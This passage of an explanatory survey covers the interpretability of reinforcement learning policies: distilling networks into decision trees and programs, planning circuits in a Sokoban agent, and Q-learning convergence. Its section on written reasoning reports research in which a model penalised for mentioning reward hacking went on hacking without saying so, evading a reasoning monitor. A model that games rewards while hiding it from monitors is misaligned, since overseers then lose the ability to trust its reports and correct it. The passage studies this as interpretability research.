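acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of target - rpm over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

Suppose the last five readings are 0.396, 0.397, 0.398, 0.399 and 0.400. On the centre line, the three terms are 0.159, 0.002 and −0.049, so the acceleration is 0.11. Away from the centre line, the engine has already reached its target and the acceleration is −0.05. The calculation takes about 20 operations, only slightly more than the MountainCar policy. An engineer would also recognise the purpose of each term. The first moves the engine towards its target speed, the second corrects a persistent gap, and the third dampens sudden changes.

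### From a network to a readable policy

Most of these policies began as neural networks. Training a network is usually easier than searching directly for a good tree or program, so researchers train the network and then distil it. The simplest distillation method is behaviour cloning, in which the network controls the agent for a number of episodes and a standard algorithm fits a tree to the recorded pairs of states and actions.

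The tree's training examples contain only states that the network reached. If the tree pushes the wrong way once in MountainCar, the car may end up halfway up a slope at a speed that the network never had there. The tree has no examples for this state, so it is likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from the states in the examples.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) addresses this by collecting data from the tree's own episodes:

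1. Fit a tree to the network's episodes, as in behaviour cloning.
2. Let the tree control the agent and record the states it reaches.
3. Calculate which action the network would take in each of these states.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* compared roughly 40,000 distilled policies and found that DAgger produced better policies than behaviour cloning on simple control problems and on MuJoCo robots.

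DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues introduced, gives more weight to states in which a mistake would be costly. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return from s when the network chooses every action, and the other term is the return if the agent takes the worst action once and the network chooses every action after that. Two states in cart-pole serve as an example.

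| State | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole upright and still | 150 | 149 | 1 |
| Pole about to fall to the right | 5 | 145 | 140 |

In the upright state the agent can push either way, because it can correct the push a moment later. In the other state a push to the left loses nearly all of the remaining reward. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to the weights, so if the agent visited both states equally often, the second appears 140 times as often as the first. Training then uses the tree's limited number of questions on the states where a wrong action can lose the most reward. With more than two actions the weight is a cruder measure, because it is calculated as if every mistake were the worst possible one.

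Bastani and colleagues also proved a guarantee for this kind of weighting. If some states are critical, DAgger's guarantee allows a loss that grows with the square of the episode's length. With the weights, the loss grows only in proportion to the length, as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states. The proof does not extend to decision trees, however, so VIPER is a heuristic that they justified by experiment.

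| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the top three rows are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. A 127-node VIPER tree scored 20, so gaining the last point required a tree six times as large. A person who wants to read the policy would probably prefer the 127-node tree.

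The tree for simplified Pong had a fault despite its perfect score. It kept the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen in all 50 test games, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues located the bad decision in the tree, added one question at the top to override it, and proved that the corrected tree never loses. They could repair the tree because they could read it, but they needed the verification program to find the fault, even though the tree had only 15 questions.

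Verma and colleagues used a similar procedure for their racing programs. They searched for programs that matched a network's actions, and regularly added situations from the program's own laps to the comparison. People contributed more here, because they first wrote a sketch that restricted the search to standard engineering controllers joined by if-statements. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching did not produce a program that could finish a race. So the program's readability came partly from the people who wrote the sketch.

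The programs were slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds per lap instead of 54.3 on the easier track and 158.9 instead of 109.7 on the harder one. But on four tracks not used in training, the network crashed every time and the programs finished every race. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a more direct search, which found simple programs that could swing up a pendulum almost as well as the original policies.

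### Recent distillation results

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, and some researchers now train trees directly on the reward. Distillation is still common, and its newest results follow the same pattern as the early ones. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. In MountainCar, the tree needed 102 steps on average and the network 101. The tree scored 5,023 to the network's 8,898 in the half-cheetah task, and 1,815 to 3,917 in a task with a two-legged walker. One tree for landing a spacecraft outscored its network, 233 to 149.

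Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. Their method removes the nodes that the agent visits least, runs the smaller tree, and restores nodes if the reward has dropped too far. The check is necessary because a rarely visited node may be the one that prevents a crash. A cart-pole tree went from eight leaves to six without losing performance. In a version of the landing task with continuous actions, the results were more erratic:

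| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves scored higher than the one with 116, and it passed 200, the score that counts as solving the task. Rewards varied by 90 points or more between episodes, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that much of the original tree was unnecessary, and a person could read the smaller tree's 31 questions in a few minutes.

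The placement of a tree's questions matters as well as their number. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared trees with 3 to 31 questions. Given enough questions, trees that grew one branch at a time generally came closer to the network's reward than trees that filled every level. The method of Deproost and colleagues adds a formula where the network's Q-function predicts the worst results for the current formulas. In the continuous version of MountainCar, this took about 6 formulas on average, compared with 14 for random placement, and the returns were almost equal (90.8 and 91.9, against 93.7 for the network). In BipedalWalker, even 117 formulas achieved a return of only 226, compared with the network's 313.

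Readable policies can match networks on small control problems, but on robots with many joints and games with many objects, they often lose a large part of the reward or become too big to read. In Seaquest, an Atari game whose object-centric version has 180 input values, none of the policies in the large comparison reached the required score.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

Whether a distilled tree replaces the network or only explains it also determines how to judge the tree. A tree that replaces the network should earn a high reward, and it does not matter whether it takes the same actions. A tree that explains the network should take the same actions, even the bad ones. The usual measure of this is fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action:

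fidelity = (number of states with the same action) / (number of states)

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the policy with higher fidelity to the network earns less reward. In a version with numbers filled in, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The network moves left nine times and then down, which earns 33. Reaching the right-hand end earns 32.5. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on nine of its ten moves, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the network on every move before it reaches the end, but it collects the reward there. The policy that always goes right is clearly the better replacement for the network, although the other policy better describes what the network does, apart from the one move that matters most.

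The same thing happens in practice. Qian and colleagues distilled a weak spacecraft-landing network into a decision tree and into a logistic regression. The regression calculates a score for each action, much like the MountainCar policy.

| Copy | Fidelity | Return, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The regression is the better choice for landing the spacecraft. The tree explains the network slightly better, but it still mispredicts the network's action in more than a fifth of states. If its errors were independent, it would correctly predict ten actions in a row only 8% of the time. In an earlier study, Qian and Zhao found that a RoadRunner tree scored better than its network but agreed with it in only 54.7% of states, so it would be a very poor explanation of the network even though it would be a good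 replacement.

The training method should depend on how the tree will be used. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) fits trees to maximise total reward instead of the number of actions that match the network's, which suits a tree meant to replace the network. VIPER's weights have a similar effect, because they allow the tree's actions to differ from the network's in states where the choice matters little. The tree may then give a wrong explanation of why the network did something odd but harmless.

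By contrast, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils a tree only as a stand-in for the agent and derives its explanations from the tree. If the explanations are fluent, readers may not notice where the tree and the agent differ.

Mathematical proofs have the same limit. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 questions for each agent and tests their fidelity on 20,000 held-out examples. A proof that such a tree is safe applies to an agent that uses the tree, but it applies to the network only if the two agree in every state that the proof covers. High average fidelity cannot establish that.

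### Policies that choose at random

All the policies so far take the same action every time they are in the same state. Many networks instead output probabilities and draw the action at random. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, the logistic regression of Qian and colleagues gives action 6 a probability of about 65%, action 0 about 23% and action 8 about 13%. Their agent always takes the most likely action, so a person can predict it. If the agent drew its action from these probabilities, a person could follow the whole calculation and still predict the wrong action about a third of the time. With similar probabilities at every step, the most likely action would come up ten times in a row only about 1% of the time.

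A stochastic policy whose action probabilities a person can calculate is simulatable if those probabilities count as its output. If the action itself counts as the output, the policy is simulatable only if the person also has the random number that the computer drew.

Always taking the most likely action removes the problem, but it changes the policy and sometimes makes it worse. For example, suppose three squares lie in a row with the goal in the middle, and the agent may start in either outer square but can't tell them apart. A policy that always goes right reaches the goal from the left square but runs into the wall forever from the right one. A policy that chooses left or right by coin toss reaches the goal from both, in two moves on average.

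Randomness also complicates distillation, because the same state can appear in the data with different actions. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) sampled the network's action three times in each state and fitted a tree with 199 nodes. The tree chose the network's likeliest action in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when it covered the three highest-ranked actions, so most mismatches were probably between similarly ranked actions. A collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total was both harder to read and less faithful, with 63.3% agreement, possibly because it averaged the conflicting samples while the small tree chose the most common action. Verma and colleagues avoided these difficulties by limiting their programs to deterministic policies, and left random policies to future work.

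### Policies with memory

In the three-square example, an agent with memory can do better than a coin toss. It goes right first, and if it still sees an outer square, it goes left. This always works within two moves, but to predict the agent's action, a person needs to know both the current observation and whether the agent has already tried going right.

A short memory adds little work, since a person can write down the last five engine readings that the racing program needs. Recurrent networks, which are neural networks with memory, are much harder to simulate because they carry a list of numbers from one step to the next and update the whole list each time. With 32 numbers, a simple recurrent network needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 multiplications per step just to combine the old values. Unless a computer supplies the list, a person has to work through every earlier step to find the action at step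 50, which takes more than 50,000 multiplications in total.

A finite-state controller is a more readable alternative. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) explains that such a controller has a limited number of memory states, each with one action, and that the observations determine which state comes next. The three-square policy needs only two states, "go right" and "go left". A person can simulate it by keeping a finger on the current state in a diagram.

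*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a way to obtain a finite-state machine from a trained network. The method inserts components that restrict the network's memory and observations to a limited set of values, so that a computer can list the states and the transitions between them. It then merges states to make the machine smaller. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) found that merging can combine states with different meanings. The smaller machine is easier to simulate, but a person may no longer be able to say what each state stands for. Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the unmerged machine and simplified it while keeping the policy's important decision points.

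The distinction between replacing and explaining applies here too. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that researchers treat the machine as equivalent to the original agent, although the agent only acts as if it followed the machine and works differently inside.

A person can follow some policies only while the policy's memory stays the same. In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), the agent has a set of short programs, and a neural network decides which one to run next. A person can follow each program line by line but cannot work out which program will come after it. The paper extracts a state machine from that network to make its choices clearer. However, the state machine's transitions depend on compressed codes that another network calculates from images, so a person can follow it only if a computer supplies the codes.

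## Can a neural network policy be understood part by part?

Most neural network policies are far too large for a person to simulate. A fairly small one that plays a box-pushing game on a 10-by-10 grid needs more than 60 million multiplications to choose a single move. A person who took five seconds for each multiplication would need about ten years. The practical question is whether such a network is at least decomposable.

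Single weights and neurons rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers look for larger parts, such as a group of neurons or a recurring pattern of activity. To understand a part, they have to show what it means, confirm by a causal test that the agent uses it that way, and measure how much of the agent's behaviour it covers. It is easy to mislabel a part. Suppose a neuron in a Pong agent is active whenever the ball is high. The enemy's paddle follows the ball, so the neuron may respond to the paddle instead, and hiding the paddle would show which. The policy may also ignore the neuron, so a researcher has to change the neuron's value and see whether the agent moves as expected. Even if it does, the neuron may matter in only a few situations.

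### Structure imposed in training

Designers can build parts into a network before training it. A concept bottleneck uses quantities that people named in advance. Attention and modular training impose only a structure, so people have to find out after training what each part does.

An attention layer gives each region or object in the input a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

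wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

If the ball, the agent's paddle and the enemy's paddle have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then multiplies each weight by a list of numbers that describes the object, and adds the results. The weights are easy to read, but they don't show how much the agent relies on each object. If the numbers for the ball are around 0.1 and those for the agent's paddle around 2, the ball contributes about 0.07 and the paddle about 0.49. The weights also don't show what the rest of the network does with the result. They can rule out an explanation of the agent's behavior only if the network discards every object with a low weight. For example, an agent that receives nothing about the enemy's paddle cannot be copying it.

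Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained policy networks to separate into modules, which are groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the outside. They gave each neuron a position on a plane and penalised long connections:

penalty = λ Σ log((d − d₀)|w| + 1)

Here w is a connection's weight, d is its length, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and d₀ adjusts how much length counts compared with weight. Because of the logarithm, a few strong connections are penalised less than many weak ones. If d − d₀ is 1, the penalty is 2 × log 2 = 1.39 for two weights of 1 and log 3 = 1.10 for a single weight of 2. During training, the algorithm also swapped the positions of neurons when this lowered the penalty, so that useful connections became short.

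The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They controlled agents that moved through small grids to a goal or a key, sometimes past moving obstacles. As the penalty increased, the networks split into a module for each axis of movement, such as one for left and right and another for up and down.

To test these meanings, Soligo and colleagues altered the modules and ran 10,000 episodes. In the key task, they disabled the up-down module by setting all its parameters to −50, and the agent made 95% fewer vertical moves. They also reversed the sign of every parameter in the module. Normally, 37 vertical moves ended in success for each one that ended in failure, but after the reversal, 103 ended in failure for each success. The module therefore affects both whether the agent moves vertically and in which direction.

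At the penalty where modules first appeared, returns were 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the two obstacle tasks, but only 0.8% lower in the key task. The networks also had about 90% fewer parameters, or fewer still, which makes them easier to inspect. In Pong, the remaining connections showed that the policy depended heavily on the opponent's position, the same fault that Delfosse and colleagues had found with a decision tree.

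The modules' meanings are coarse. A person who knows that a module handles vertical movement still can't predict whether the agent will go up or down from a given square. The inputs were also lists of coordinates, which already separate the axes. Soligo and colleagues describe the work as a preliminary demonstration in simple environments.

### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers can also look for parts in networks that were not designed to be readable. The most detailed work of this kind in reinforcement learning is on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

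In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that plays Sokoban very well. It is model-free, yet it rivals agents that plan with an explicit environment model, and it solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move. It might have learned to plan, or just a large collection of rules of thumb that look like planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) aim to distinguish the two in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition of planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

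The network's structure made the search easier. It has three layers, and each layer's memory consists of 32 grids, called channels, that match the board square by square. Each layer therefore stores 32 numbers for each square. The network updates its memory in three rounds, called ticks, before every move.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. They defined two labels for each square. One is the direction in which a box will next leave the square, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. For example, if the agent will push a box right from square A to square B and then up, the box label is "right" for A and "up" for B. The labels describe the future, so they are known for certain only once the episode is over.

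The team then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict the labels from the network's memory. For each possible label k, a probe calculates a weighted sum of the square's 32 numbers g:

scoreₖ = wₖ,₁g₁ + wₖ,₂g₂ + … + wₖ,₃₂g₃₂

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. With five labels, it has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself, so if it predicts well, the network must already have done most of the computation. The training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from another 1,000. Most squares have the label "never", and a probe that always predicted this label would look accurate, so Bush and colleagues used a performance measure that counts all five labels equally. The probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, which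 suggests that the network stores the information about a square at that square.

When the team decoded the labels for every square, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans predicted its later actions better.

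So far, this gives the numbers a meaning but does not show that the agent uses them. For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's weights for a label to the numbers for a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

This always raises the score of label k by the sum of the squared weights. They added the weights for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction along it. A trial counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

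| Layer | Agent's route changed | With random weights | Box's route changed | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent usually followed the altered plan for the rest of the episode. The random weights were a baseline for how often any disturbance of similar size would have had the same effect. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route, so some random changes must have worked quite often. The contrast was clearest for boxes in layer 3, at 80.6% against 4.1% with random weights. The team made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would have been.

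Bush and colleagues found further evidence by saving a copy of the network after every million training steps, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans probes could read well were also the ones that solved more levels when they had extra time.

### How the network makes its plan

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network arrives at it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another DRC network and found that they did not need probes, because many individual channels already had a meaning. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

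| Group | Channels | Meaning | Success in changing the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | direction in which the agent will leave a square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | several directions at once | not given |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | the agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | the same, copied to every square | 99.7% |
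| Objects | 8 | mainly the positions of targets | not given |
| No label | 21 | unknown | not given |

The last column shows the results of a causal test on 10,000 moves, in which the team edited the channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action. The score for agent movement is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. Edits based on earlier probes scored 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan, which makes probe-based edits less effective.

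Some path channels cover about the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over, and then the second move is transferred to a short-term channel.

Because the channels have meanings, the weights between them can be interpreted too. These weights form kernels, small grids that the network applies identically at every square. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start a path next to them. Others extend the path one square at a time.

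Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 7. In the finished plan, the "right" channel is active on squares 1 to 6. The network first activates it on square 1, where the box is, and on square 6, next to the target. After one extension, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active, and after two, all six are. Starting only from the box would have taken five extensions. Separate kernels make a path turn, and their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

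Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path. The same kernels then carry these values back along the path and erase the last few moves, so a different route can develop. To test this, the team made the values at one wall positive in a level that required backtracking. The network no longer abandoned the route, and its plan went straight through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, which also use negative values for other purposes.

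The network also has to choose between routes that are equally good. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other. If "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and each loses half of the other's value at every update, the values become 0.55 and 0.40, then 0.35 and 0.13, then 0.29 and −0.05, so only "down" is still positive. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

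These kernels encode which square a move leads to, so they are part of an environment model, even though the agent counts as model-free. "Model-free" describes how people built and trained the agent, which may still learn a model during training.

The mechanism also explains why the agent prefers the path that connects first, which the reward function alone would not reveal. The agent normally takes the shorter route, but only because a shorter path connects sooner. Since each step reduces its reward by 0.1, one would expect it to compare the lengths of routes instead. Taufeeque and colleagues set up the network's memory with two partly finished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter.

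They call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. This agent's goal differs only slightly, and harmlessly, from the reward.

### How much of the agent the account covers

To measure how much the agent depends on its path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from the previous step but let them recalculate their values from the current picture. When they did this to all 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels, which have a known role in planning, therefore matter much more, but the other channels also contribute.

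The labels are only approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the later movements of the boxes and agent. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.66 for the box channels, which accounts for about 44% of the variation. It was 0.51 for the agent channels, 0.48 for the combined channels and 0.40 for the channels without a label, not much lower than for the combined ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their simple method could not capture gradual changes or routes that the network evaluated and discarded.

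Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second, and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't predict when it will switch. Moving the agent by one square can also change its plan for no apparent reason. Someone using the account to forecast a whole episode would therefore get some routes wrong.

This account of the network was still good enough to diagnose and repair a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards and could not solve one zigzag level on boards larger than 15 by 15. The path channels showed that the plan faded as it got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 strengthened it, and the network then solved the level on boards of up to 25 by 25. A larger increase could make the plan chaotic or leave it stuck on a wrong path.

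Four other separately trained DRC networks had similar path channels and kernels, so the result holds across these training runs. It may still depend on the network's design, because the network's memory matches the board square by square. A network that controls a robot or writes text has no board on which to look for arrows. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

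### Written reasoning as a set of readable parts

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. Such models are much larger than a Sokoban network, but many write out their reasoning before they answer, which appears to make them understandable part by part. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) explains that one pass through the network produces a quick response, which is not enough for difficult mathematics or programming. The model therefore writes down an intermediate thought, reads it back in on the next pass, and continues until it is ready to answer. The resulting text is called a chain of thought.

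Anyone can read this text without first working out what its parts mean, which is an advantage over the Sokoban channels. Unlike an ordinary post-hoc explanation, the text can also affect the answer, because the model writes it first and then uses it as input, so it serves as a form of memory.

Written reasoning does not make a model decomposable. The model runs a complete pass through an opaque network to produce each word, and it may use a sentence differently from the way a reader would understand it. It may also base its answer on something it never writes down. The sentences are easy to read, but whether they cause the answer, and whether they include everything that influenced it, are open questions. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that written reasoning is an unreliable report of what led a model to its answer.

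### Predicting a model's other answers

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. In the paper's example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

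To carry out the test, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation. People then inferred, where they could, how the model would answer, using the explanation first and their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Questions for which the explanation implied no answer did not count. The main score is

precision = (inferences that match the model's answer) / (questions with an inference)

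If people can infer answers to six of the ten questions an explanation leads to, and five of those answers are right, the precision is 5/6, or 83%. A second score, generality, measures how varied the questions with inferred answers are. An explanation about all birds applies to a wider range of questions than one about eagles.

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were leading models at the time. In one task, the models answered general-knowledge questions with yes or no. In the other, they chose the response people would prefer, which is the job of a reward model. For the second task, GPT-4 made the inferences in place of people.

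| Task | GPT-3.5, reasoning before the answer | GPT-3.5, explanation afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning before the answer | GPT-4, explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a response | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

A precision of around 80% on yes-or-no questions is not very high, since random guesses would be right half the time. Reasoning that came before the answer was no more helpful than an explanation added afterwards, although only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues also asked people to judge how plausible the explanations were, based on their facts and logic, and the correlation between plausibility and precision was only about 0.02. Training a model to produce explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily make its behaviour easier to predict.

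The test does not isolate how much the explanation helps people predict a model's answers. On the yes-or-no task, the models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly, and people's inferences about the related questions were right 79.8% of the time on average. Someone who ignored the explanation and gave the correct answer might have done nearly as well. Later studies compare predictions with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this in two phases, with human participants and language models as judges.

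*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison with five language models as predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Each predictor saw a transcript of a model's behaviour, either alone or with that model's explanation. For two Qwen models of very different sizes, the explanations did not improve predictions. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. Mayne and colleagues (2026) had reported that explanations improved predictions, and the difference in results may be due to the tasks.

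Despite the name, this property differs from Lipton's simulatability because it concerns the model's answers, not its calculation. A complete list of a network's weights describes the calculation perfectly but would be useless for this test. The description "this model agrees with whatever the user says" might let someone predict thousands of answers without revealing anything about how the model calculates them.

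### When training changes the reasoning

Training did not push the Sokoban channels to look good to a reader, because the reward depended only on the puzzle. With written reasoning, training can act on the words themselves. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

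Over the training run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the text would have thought that the problem was going away. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as also reporting a 26% increase in signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same amount, then for every 1,000 at the start, there were 1,260 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to 459, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to 801.

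The 61% is the fall in how often words associated with hacking appeared. The number of shortcuts mentioned may have fallen by a different amount, since the model may also have written less about those it did mention. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, these words stayed about as frequent, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Both results come from small experiments, and the run with the penalty was not part of any released model. Google cites the finding as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

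Even when a model's written reasoning is left alone, it may not cover everything the model does. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more work without writing it down. A problem that once took a page of reasoning may take a few lines, or none. Each sentence would be as readable as before, but the text would account for less of what the model does.

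## When is the training of an agent transparent?

Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency was the linear model, whose training provably converges to a unique solution. A comparable proof exists for reinforcement learning agents that store a separate number for every state and action, but no such proof covers deep reinforcement learning in general.

### Tables and networks

Q-learning is a standard algorithm for learning a Q-function from experience. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry:

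Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in brackets. In the grid world with four squares, every action in the goal square earns 1. If α is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and all entries start at 0, the first action in the goal square raises that action's entry to 0.1, and repeating the action raises it to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.2. The entry gradually approaches 100, which is the value of earning 1 forever at this discount rate. The best entries for the two neighbouring squares then approach 99.

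Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct Q-values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The rewards must be bounded, γ must be below 1, and the agent must never stop trying every action in every state. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the entry can move any distance from its starting value, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random fluctuations die out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both requirements. This is algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, because the final Q-values do not depend on the starting values or on chance.

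The proof describes the limit, which may take many repetitions to approach. In the example, each repetition removes 0.1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about 690 repetitions. The proof also doesn't determine the agent's policy, because several policies can fit the same Q-values. All four actions in the goal square are equally good, so the agent's choice there depends on how the program breaks ties.

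This detail mattered when Kohler and colleagues distilled the results of Q-learning into trees. Q-learning found an optimal policy in all 100 runs. When the program broke ties at random, VIPER almost always turned that policy into the best one-test tree. When the program took whichever tied action came first in its list, the agent usually went left in the goal square. The policy then used three actions (right, down and left), so a one-test tree, which has only two leaves, could not copy it exactly. One faulty tree goes right in the left column and left in the right column, so an agent that starts in the top row moves back and forth forever. The tie-breaking rule made no difference to the original agent's reward, but it could ruin the readable copy, even though the training algorithm came with a proof.

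Tables are useless for images, because an agent will hardly ever see the same image twice. A neural network can estimate values for new states, but its states share weights, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. A small textbook example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model has a single weight w and gives one state the value w and another the value 2w. The agent moves from the first state to the second and never earns any reward, so both values should be 0. With the same α and γ as before, the update after this move is

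w ← w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

If w starts at 1, it reaches about 107 after 50 such updates. It keeps growing if training repeats this move and rarely includes what happens after the second state. A table would have separate entries for the two states, and both would go to 0. Researchers have found ways to make such divergence less common in deep reinforcement learning, but they have no general proof that training converges, let alone that it finds the best policy.

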